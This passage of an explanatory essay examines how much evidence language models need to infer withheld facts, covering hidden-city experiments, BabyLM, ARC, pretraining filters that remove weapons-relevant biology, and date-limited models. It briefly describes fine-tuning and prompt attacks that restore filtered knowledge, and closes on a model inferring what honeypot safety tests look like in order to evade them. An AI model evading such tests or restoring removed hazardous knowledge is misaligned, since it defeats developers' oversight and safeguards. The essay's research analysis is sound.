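The minimum is even smaller for the hidden functions. Two input-output pairs determine an affine function, which has the form *ax* + *b*. If 4 gives 14 and 10 gives 32, the output rises by 18 while the input rises by 6, so *a* is 3 and *b* is 2. Treutlein and colleagues put the number of relevant training documents at about 5,000 per function. For a function such as *x* − 1, which the model learned only from input-output pairs, about 2,500 of these documents gave an output, covering each of 198 possible inputs about 13 times.

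Two pairs are enough only if the learner knows that the function is affine. In the earlier example, 19 gave 6 and 30 gave 10. A learner who assumed an affine function would conclude that *a* is 4/11, but the real rule was to divide by 3 and round down. Many functions fit any given list of pairs, so a learner can identify the right one only if it already prefers some functions over others.

The other tasks have small minimums too:

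| Task | Least that could suffice | What the learner must already know | Documents used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 3 exact distances | Where the reference cities are | 5,045 per city |
| Functions | 2 input-output pairs | That the function is affine | About 5,000 per function |
| Coins | 122 flips, to be right 90% of the time | That the bias is either 70% or 80% | 1,500 per coin, each used four times |
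| Parity Learning | 8 suitable sums | That each variable is 0 or 1 | 32,000 |
| Mixture of Functions | 2 documents, one from each function | The five possible functions, and that two are in use | 6,000 |

Much of the data in the last column is repetitive. In Parity Learning, only 246 different sums carry any information once repeated variables cancel out, so the 32,000 documents repeat the same few facts many times. In Mixture of Functions, five random documents would include both functions about 94 per cent of the time.

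### Telling two coins apart

Coins is the only task for which even an ideal learner needs a lot of evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely. An observer flips it *n* times and guesses 80 per cent if the number of heads exceeds some threshold *t*. How large must *n* be for the guess to be right 90 per cent of the time?

If the probability of heads is *p*, the number of heads in *n* flips averages *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For the 70 per cent coin, the average is 0.7*n* and the standard deviation is 0.458√*n*. For the 80 per cent coin, they are 0.8*n* and 0.4√*n*.

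When *n* is large, the number of heads roughly follows a normal curve, and a tenth of a normal curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above its average. The threshold must therefore be 1.28 standard deviations above the first average and 1.28 below the second:

*t* = 0.7*n* + 1.28 × 0.458√*n*

*t* = 0.8*n* − 1.28 × 0.4√*n*

Setting these equal gives 0.1*n* = 1.28 × 0.858√*n*, so √*n* is about 11 and *n* is about 121. Treutlein and colleagues calculated the exact probabilities instead of using the normal curve and got 122. To be right 95 per cent of the time, an observer needs 200 flips.

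Larger differences take far fewer flips to detect. By the same method, about 38 flips distinguish a 70 per cent coin from a fair one, and 9 show which side it favours. GPT-3.5 had 1,500 flips of each coin and still couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones, so a shortage of evidence doesn't explain its failure.

The models' failure to tell 70 from 80 per cent is more striking. Each head multiplies the odds of 80 over 70 by 8/7, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. The researchers set the proportions in the training data, so a coin that favoured heads 70 per cent of the time had 1,050 heads and 450 tails. Together, those flips favour 70 over 80 by more than 10¹⁸ to one, but models trained on them still preferred 80.

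### What the ratios leave out

Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 5,045 documents, but they did not try to use as few examples as possible, and they left the question of how many a model needs to later research. GPT-3.5 might have named Paris after 500 documents, or it might still have failed after 4,000. An ideal reasoner would need only 3 examples, but we can't conclude from these counts that GPT-3.5 needs about 1,700 times as much evidence.

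Some of the documents may also have been needed for reasons other than the evidence they contained. Fine-tuning works in small steps, and the models took about 800 steps in Locations, 1,500 in Functions and 6,000 in Coins. Training repeatedly on a smaller dataset could provide as many steps, but the model might then memorise particular wordings. The researchers varied the wording to prevent this.

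The minimums also ignore how hard the calculation is. Someone with paper can solve eight parity equations by elimination, but parity is known to be hard for learning algorithms. Ran Raz proved that a learner with too little memory needs exponentially more examples to learn parity as the number of variables grows. Eight variables are too few for this to matter much, and a language model has plenty of memory. Still, the proof shows that the number of examples needed can depend on how a learner works as well as on how much information each example contains.

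### Experiments that vary the number of examples

No public study seems to have measured how a model's ability to infer a hidden fact changes with fewer fine-tuning documents. Some related experiments vary the number of examples in other settings.

*MatheMagic* (2025) tested whether models could work out altered rules of arithmetic from between 0 and 512 examples in the prompt. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples, then levelled off. The smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no clear improvement at any number. Llama 3 8B reached 32.7 per cent, then got much worse with more than 128 examples. The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on the model, and extra examples can worsen performance. These results are weak evidence about how many examples a model needs in training, because a prompt puts them all in view at once.

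The best evidence from fine-tuning concerns personas. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* varied the size of the training dataset along with settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes. When training could change every layer, how far a trait spread to a new domain still often depended on how well the model had learned it in the original one. This suggests that more examples spread a trait mainly by teaching it more thoroughly. When training could change only three neighbouring layers, unsafe behaviour spread more readily if those layers were early in the model than if they were late.

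In practice, researchers disagree about how many examples are enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies models that misbehave widely after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It requires at least 4,000 training examples to reduce the chance that a weak effect comes from too little data. This minimum is a precaution rather than a measured threshold, and other experiments have used far fewer examples. Terry changed a model's political answers with about 100 examples of favourite sports teams, though not in the direction he was testing for. Imran and colleagues used 300 questions and answers for each of three chatbots, which taught GPT-4o to recognise one of them.

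What a small dataset does to a model may matter more than the dataset's size. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, after which it matched or beat OpenAI's o1-preview on several benchmarks. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the 1,000. The paper's explanation is that the ability was already in the pretrained weights and the examples only brought it out.

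The same may be true of personas. Pretraining data includes plenty of nineteenth-century prose, so fine-tuning on a few old bird names only has to make the model write that way. But nothing in GPT-3.5's weights linked City 50337 to Paris before fine-tuning. The small persona datasets therefore don't show that a model could learn a hidden fact from equally few documents.

### Five examples per word

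Someone also had to choose the 1,000 reasoning examples carefully from 59,000. The Kalamang result that used the least text relied on selected examples too. Five retrieved examples for each word, about 850 tokens in all, led to higher scores for translation into Kalamang than the whole book, which is more than a hundred times as long.

A program picked those examples from a collection of 1,239 sentence pairs, about 15,600 tokens in total, and picked a new set for each sentence to be translated, so the whole collection was available as evidence. The result shows that a model can translate one sentence from a small part of the collection if a program finds the right part, but not that anyone could learn Kalamang from 850 tokens.

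Languages also contain much that no learner can infer. Nothing else in Kalamang implies that *bal* means "dog", so the data must include that fact at least once. The reference translations of the 100 test sentences use 374 different Kalamang words, counting inflected forms separately, and fewer than half of them appear in the 1,239 pairs. A good reader can build some of the missing forms from known parts, as with *lenget* from *leng*, but has to guess at a word whose root is missing. Inferring a hidden city or function is much easier in this respect because all the documents give evidence about a single unknown.

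More data of the right kind did help. Aycock and colleagues added the word list to the whole book, which raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 34.4 to 38.3. Adding the benchmark's 400 parallel sentences as well raised it to 43.7. Those 400 pairs take up fewer than 5,000 tokens. The book's explanations are more than 16 times as long as the pairs and added at most 3.6 points to the score from its examples alone.

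### What a child hears and what a model reads

These counts exclude pretraining, which taught the models English, geography and Python. Children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many and still do worse than people on many tests.

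The ratio is even larger for some recent models. Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which is nearly 12 trillion words at roughly three-quarters of a word per token, and more than 100,000 times what a child needs. The ratio overstates how much data a model needs to learn English alone, because Llama 3 learned other things from much of that text, such as programming and dozens of other languages.

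BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on an amount of text closer to what a person encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for this year's entries, again sets the upper limit at 100 million words. A smaller track allows 10 million. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the standard tracks let a model go through its text up to ten times but don't limit computing power. The competition therefore mainly tests how much a model can learn from limited text.

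*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) reviewed the results of the competition and related experiments. The most common test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and their pooled judgement scores 96.

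Rarer constructions are harder for these models. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of the constructions that linguists usually cite to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. It did little better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Children hear roughly that many words by about the age of five, when their grammar becomes adult-like.

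These comparisons may even make the models look more data-efficient than they are. A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words processes a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The highest-scoring BabyLM model also drew a third of its training text from Cosmopedia, a collection written by another language model that was trained on a far larger corpus. The count of 100 million words excludes that earlier training. However, a child also learns from gestures, visible objects and a parent's attention, while most of these models have only text.

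Training language models on text closer to what children hear has not closed the gap between models and children. Models trained on speech to children do about as well on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia, and other comparisons have had mixed results. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways.

In practice, the amount of data used in pretraining is less of a drawback than the ratio suggests, because a developer pretrains a model only once and can then use it to read a Kalamang grammar, locate a hidden city and do many other tasks.

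### Why familiar answers need less evidence

What pretraining provides, in statistical terms, is a prior: a set of expectations about which answers are likely before any new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two answers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one answer ÷ its probability under the other)

In the two-coin example, a learner who starts out thinking that 80 per cent coins are nine times as common as 70 per cent ones is 90 per cent sure that the coin is an 80 per cent one before seeing any flips. If the learner instead thinks that 80 per cent coins are a thousand times rarer than 70 per cent ones, it will take about 270 flips of an 80 per cent coin, on average, to bring the odds to even.

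*Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a line of research, beginning with a 2021 paper by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, that treats in-context learning as a version of this calculation. In this view, the examples in a prompt are evidence about a hidden task, and the model favours tasks that pretraining has made familiar. *Beyond Prediction* also checks that its examples fit only one concept, because if several fit, a model that gives a wrong answer may just have a different prior from the researchers'.

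A strong prior favours well-known places, which can help or hurt when a model infers a hidden city from distances. Ten noisy distances are enough to identify Paris because it is by far the best-known place in the area they point to. Identifying a village in the same area would take much more precise evidence, since it has hundreds of neighbours.

GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul, which is about 350 kilometres away. An ideal reasoner would not have made this error, because 500 distances are enough to locate a city to within about 8 kilometres. Treutlein and colleagues attribute the mistake to a strong bias from pretraining.

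The model's limited precision may have contributed. Treating Ankara as Istanbul makes a distance wrong by at most 350 kilometres, and by about 220 on average, because many of the reference cities lie to one side of the line between the two. GPT-3.5's typical error on distances was 283 kilometres even for the cities it identified correctly. Mistaking Ankara for Istanbul therefore left errors no larger than usual, and training may have done little to correct them. A model trained by gradient descent can stop at a familiar answer that fits the data about as well as its precision allows, whereas under Bayes' rule enough evidence overcomes any prior that gives the right answer some chance.

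The hardest case would be an answer the model has no concept of. Updating by Bayes' rule can't produce such an answer, because odds that start at zero stay at zero regardless of the evidence. A model can form new concepts in training, as it must have done throughout pretraining, but none of the hidden-fact experiments measured how much data that takes.

### Rules from a handful of examples

Most results on hidden facts and Kalamang come from models released by 2024. Since then, models have become far better at working out an unfamiliar rule from very few examples. The best-known test of this is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. *BDH-CQ* (2026), for example, uses ARC to test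 whether a model can learn an unfamiliar task from demonstrations alone, with no change to its weights.

On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, a leading model scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive environments, where the solver has to discover the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.50 per cent. In September, the foundation measured Astra at 62.7 per cent on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's context, so the score depends heavily on the set-up.

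This progress is a good reason not to treat the 2024 results as an upper limit. A test that every model did very poorly on in one year was close to solved, or more than half solved, within another year and a half. GPT-3.5's failure to locate a city from 200 distances in its prompt is poor evidence about what Astra could do with ten distances. Some of the improvement may come from a better prior, because developers can train models on public ARC puzzles and similar ones, but a model with a better prior would need less evidence in the other tasks too.

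But ARC doesn't measure inference from scattered training data. In the grid puzzles, all the examples are in the prompt, and the solver knows they share a rule. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver can also try something and see what happens. A model that learns about City 50337 from separate training documents has none of these advantages, and in an ordinary corpus nothing would even mark the clues as belonging together. The most useful comparison would be to fine-tune a 2026 model on the hidden cities with 10, 100 and 1,000 documents about each, but nobody appears to have published one.

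## What follows for AI systems kept from certain knowledge?

A developer who leaves a subject out of a model's training data has to estimate how much of it the model could still work out from the remaining data. If models can infer almost anything their documents imply, the developer may have to delete related subjects too. If models can make only the kinds of inference already shown in experiments, deleting the documents that discuss the subject may be enough.

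### Worst-case and realistic assumptions

A designer planning for the worst case assumes that the system will infer whatever its data imply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagined such a system in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), in which people work out the physics of another universe from short binary messages. The people represent an AI, and the senders represent the makers who underestimate it. Yudkowsky claims in the story that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

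In reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that observations must suit the question. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds under their mutual attraction, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. (The reply gives an even smaller distance, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) The frames also fit other theories. For example, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. The apple picture in the reply was generated by software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

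Under Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two theories only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Newton's theory and general relativity predict virtually the same fall for an apple, so frames of a falling apple barely change the odds. A learner that prefers simple theories would still favour Newton's, even after seeing more frames of the same kind.

Defenders of the story read it as claiming only that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others, which a learner with enough computing power could reach by searching every short theory. titotal accepts that an AI could write the equations down but doesn't count that as deducing them. How much this distinction matters to a designer depends on what else the system can do. A system that lists a withheld fact among a hundred candidates hasn't learned it, but if it can also run experiments, it may soon find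 out which candidate is right.

There is a more practical reason to assume the worst when anyone can download a model's weights. Developers can't recall the copies, so a safeguard has to withstand whatever tools people have years later. Tests offer limited reassurance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Deep Ignorance* that the attacks researchers try give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI scores is also a reason not to treat a model's current failures as permanent.

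A realistic designer assumes that the system can do what researchers have measured in similar systems, plus a margin for better models and methods. The main argument for this approach is that a designer who assumes the worst case has no point at which to stop removing information. Most facts about nature have consequences in other areas, so removing everything that bears on one pathogen could mean removing much of biology and chemistry. A designer who assumes the worst case also can't rank two designs that both leave some clues, even if one leaves far fewer. The weakness of the realistic approach is that someone has to choose the margin, and the measurements go out of date.

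### What "could infer it" means

The claim that a model "could infer" a withheld fact can refer to any of three questions:

- Do the remaining data determine the fact, so that it fits them clearly better than any alternative?
- Could some learner extract the fact with a feasible amount of data and computation?
- Does a particular model extract it?

Data can determine a fact even when no feasible learner could extract it. Usually only one key turns a long message in a modern cipher into readable text, so the message determines its contents, but no computer could try all the keys. A model can also miss a fact that another method would find. In *RASHID*, the disguised passages determined the letter table, and ordinary code-breaking software could probably have recovered it, but GPT-5.1's attempts were close to random.

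| Evidence | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three exact distances to an unknown city | Whether the data determine the fact | Yes |
| A webcam view of falling apples | Whether the data determine the fact | No, because rival theories fit equally well |
| Ran Raz's proof about parity | Whether a feasible learner could extract it | Not with too little memory, once there are many variables |
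| GPT-5.1 and the disguised languages | Whether a given model extracts it | No |
| GPT-3.5 and City 50337 | Whether a given model extracts it | Yes, 56 per cent of the time |

If a model infers a withheld fact without guessing or having seen the answer, the data must have contained enough information to infer it, and doing so must be computationally feasible. A failure shows much less, because the data may not contain the answer, the computation may be too hard, or a better model may later succeed.

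### When models have succeeded

Models have inferred unstated facts mainly when they had many consistent clues, a label to connect the clues to, an answer familiar from pretraining, or all the evidence in one prompt. A system kept from certain knowledge may meet some of these conditions, and its developer controls several of them.

A pretraining corpus contains trillions of tokens, so even careful deletion may leave many clues to the removed knowledge, but they would be mixed with unrelated and contradictory text.

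A label is easier to remove. If a developer deletes every document that names a substance, no common name connects the remaining clues. Replacing the name with a code would be a serious mistake, because the code would connect the clues instead, as it did in the City 50337 experiment. Leaving a blank is safer than using a code, but the surrounding phrases may still identify the subject, so deleting the whole document is safer still.

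The hidden fact may also concern something the model has never encountered. A model trained without any mention of France or Paris, for example, can't name Paris, whatever distances it receives. It might still learn to predict the distances accurately, and so work out that the city is about 340 kilometres south-east of London. Whether this counts as recovering the secret depends on what the developer wanted to hide. If the secret is a building's location, the coordinates are all that matter, even though they reveal nothing about French food.

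An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a model can depend on recognising an answer. An open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted existing results. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, such as the dispute over whether quasicrystals were a new kind of solid or ordinary crystals grown together, and the researchers constructed the other two. With the original names, the model was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every identifier but kept the statistics on how well each theory fitted, it scored 48 per cent, about the same as guessing.

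The model scored 100 per cent on relativity even without names, because the formula is recognisable from its algebra. Anyone who tests for reconstruction by renaming things should therefore check that the equations don't reveal the answer. Remembered history can't be the only reason for the drop, because removing the names also lowered scores on the two constructed cases, from 83 to 25 per cent. The names must have helped in some other way too.

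The remaining condition is that all the evidence is in one prompt. The Kalamang grammar meets this condition and also explains the language, because a linguist wrote it in English for other linguists. Incidental traces of a fact lack such explanations. For example, a laboratory manual may include an instruction to keep a sample cold but not the reason, which may be the fact a developer deleted. A developer can keep explanatory material out of the prompt by controlling uploads and search tools, but only while it controls how people run the model.

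### Filtering biology out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested what a model lacks when its developer removes a subject before pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some models never received text on the biology most relevant to biological weapons. For safety, the researchers measured related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself.

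To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. A program then flagged every training document with at least two of them. The strong filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the main corpus and 9.4 per cent of a smaller collection for the final stage of training. In the weak filter, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in that final collection, so the filter deleted only about 5 per cent of it. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

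The standard test of this knowledge offers four answers per question, and someone who always picked the longest would score 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a stricter version, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing the options together. On this version, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

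The filtered models failed to reconstruct the missing knowledge from the 90 per cent or more of documents that remained. This is encouraging but limited evidence. The researchers chose to delete too much rather than too little, so few useful clues may have survived. Many questions also concern particular experimental findings, which the rest of biology may not imply. The models were small, answered without written reasoning, and were trained on far less text than leading models are. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models lacked clues or were unable to use them.

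The missing knowledge was also hard to restore by fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the computing power required would not stop a determined attacker, though the expense of producing good documents might. The collection used in the attack and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

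Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was much easier. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, just as Gemini could use a Kalamang grammar that it had not learned in training. Although filtering had removed the facts, the models could still understand text about them.

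A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues add that a user who can find the right paper may gain little from having a model read it. If a model stays on a company's servers, this weakness could be useful, because the company could let trusted users consult the removed material through a database.

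O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers to make them wrong, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning a filtered model on the false papers often raised its score. They suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the test. A higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has reconstructed what was filtered out.

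*Deep Ignorance* also compares its results with other filtering studies from 2025. A study led by Lee suppressed capabilities in models of up to 500 million parameters by training them on filtered data. Filters aimed at toxic or generally harmful text have worked less well, and models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge and is harder to remove. If they are right, filtering works better for withholding a technical method than for preventing a general kind of behaviour.

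### Models that stop at a date

Training a model only on text from before a certain date should remove every later discovery at once. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and checking whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) had already proposed judging machines by whether they could produce such insights. The 1911 cut-off makes the task somewhat easier than it sounds, because the model could read Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity and his 1907 argument that acceleration and gravity have equivalent effects.

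The independent researcher Michael Hla set an earlier cut-off, 1900, and tried to get his model to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein reach general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) summarises a *Nature* article on the results. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, imitating the wording of old physics books without connecting the observations.

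The failures aren't strong evidence that the task is impossible. According to its model card, Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* has only 3.29 billion parameters, and its base model was trained on 22 billion tokens, about one seven-hundredth of Llama 3's total. The occasional good answers are also hard to interpret. According to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla's standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and he trained a stricter version without it.

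Larger projects have had the same problem. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its makers used a classifier to find text from the wrong period, but The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that facts about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations still got through. Later text can slip in when a 1925 book has a preface from 1960 or a library has recorded the wrong date. In the team's experiments, training on standard machine transcriptions of old print gave only 30 per cent of the performance that human transcriptions gave, so a date-limited model may fail at physics partly because its training text contains many misread words.

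Researchers check a model's knowledge cut-off by measuring surprisal, which is how improbable descriptions of dated events are according to the model. For talkie, surprisal rose sharply for events after 1930, peaked for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and also tested whether models could recall them. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests that later text leaked into the training data, but a wrong answer doesn't rule out a leak, because a model may fail to recall an event that its training data described.

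A model's surprisal can also rise gradually around a cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model on year-by-year histories that scholars compiled after 1840. The model's surprisal began to rise before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominated its training data for the period ended in 1820. Models trained on other old texts showed a similar rise whether or not their data stopped at 1840, so the rise doesn't prove a clean cut-off. Average surprisal is even less useful to a developer who needs to withhold one particular fact, since a single leaked document would hardly affect it.

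Simulated data avoid the problem of leaks. Zhang Jiaxin describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many artificial planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. Newton worked from observations of real planets, so this seems to be a failure of the model rather than a lack of evidence.

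*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models have no mechanism for inventing new premises, as Einstein had to do because he had too little experimental data to find general relativity by generalising from examples. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one historical case. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress, although the AI combined ideas already in the literature. A restricted system may be able to work out withheld facts in the same way, since few of them are as hard to discover as general relativity and many were once a modest step from what researchers already knew.

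### A chemistry model without gallium

A developer might test a restriction on a harmless case, such as the discovery of gallium. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev noticed a gap below aluminium in his periodic table and predicted an element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Chemists found the element four years later and named it gallium. Its atomic weight is 69.7 and its density is 5.9.

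Suppose a developer wants a chemistry model that knows nothing about gallium. The filter deletes every document that mentions the element by name in any language, by its symbol or as element 31. It also deletes documents about gallium's compounds and about Mendeleev's prediction. The corpus still contains the rest of the periodic table, with a gap between zinc and germanium, and the physics of atoms. Averaging the four neighbours of the gap gives a crude estimate of what the model could work out:

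| | Aluminium (above) | Indium (below) | Zinc (left) | Germanium (right) | Average | Gallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 27.0 | 114.8 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 69.7 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 2.7 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Melting point (°C) | 660 | 157 | 420 | 938 | 544 | 30 |

A model could infer gallium's atomic weight and roughly its density from its neighbours in the periodic table, but they are useless for predicting its melting point, which is low enough for the metal to melt in a warm hand. Quantum theory implies the right melting point in principle, but a model would need to run a demanding simulation to find it, and it could not derive the element's name from chemistry at all.

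These differences help the developer tell whether a model was trained on a fact or inferred it. A model that outputs the word "gallium", or gives 30 degrees as the melting point of element 31, was almost certainly trained on a document that the filter missed. A model that gives a weight near 70 but can't give the name or the correct melting point has probably inferred the weight. It may also give 544 degrees as the melting point with high confidence, since models readily extend patterns to cases where they don't hold.

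To test whether the model is using the missing element's neighbours, the developer could change one of their atomic weights in the training data. Changing indium's from 114.8 to 154.8 would raise the neighbours' average from 70 to 80. If the model's estimate rose with it, that would show reconstruction, while an answer that stayed at 69.7 would suggest a leak. Training a second large model for this test would be expensive, but the developer could approximate it by fine-tuning a model on an invented periodic table.

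The developer should also repeat the questions in easier conditions, first letting the model reason in writing and then putting the neighbours' properties in the prompt. If the model succeeds only when given those properties, limiting its inputs may be enough. If it succeeds without them, the developer has to remove more data or accept that the model can work out the weight. If it fails even with them, a realistic designer would have some margin, though perhaps not for long.

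A designer planning for the worst case would also have to delete information about gallium's four neighbours, and then the atomic theory that implies the melting point, which would leave very little chemistry. It would be more sensible to decide which facts about gallium need protecting, since the periodic table can stay if only the melting point matters.

### The 2024 view and later results

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues doubted that models of the time could make dangerous inferences of this kind. They also thought a real hazard could have the same structure as a simple task like Locations, but considered this unlikely.

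Later results weaken the part of this view that depends on the models' limits. The strongest models of 2026 can combine several familiar facts without writing out the steps, which GPT-4 could rarely do. A reader of the Alignment Forum post also worried that a model could use one unstated pattern it had inferred to infer another. In 2024, GPT-3.5 showed only a weak ability to combine functions it had inferred, but it was already an old model. The ability to infer hidden facts also appeared and disappeared between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMo 3, so a reassuring test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

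The part that rests on the artificial tasks has held up better. The filtered biology models and Hla's date-limited model were closer to the real situation than City 50337 was, and neither clearly reconstructed what was missing. But these models were much weaker than the leading models of their time, so we can't tell from them what a leading model would do with the same gaps in its data.

Treutlein and colleagues were also concerned about withheld knowledge of safety tests. Developers test models with honeypots, situations that tempt a model to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. Training data probably lack the exact prompts but include general discussion of the method. To evade such a test, a model would have to infer from that discussion what the test looks like. This inference meets more of the conditions for success than inferring a deleted fact about a pathogen, because the method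 has a name, uses familiar ideas and appears in many documents. Keeping only the exact prompts secret may therefore give developers little protection.
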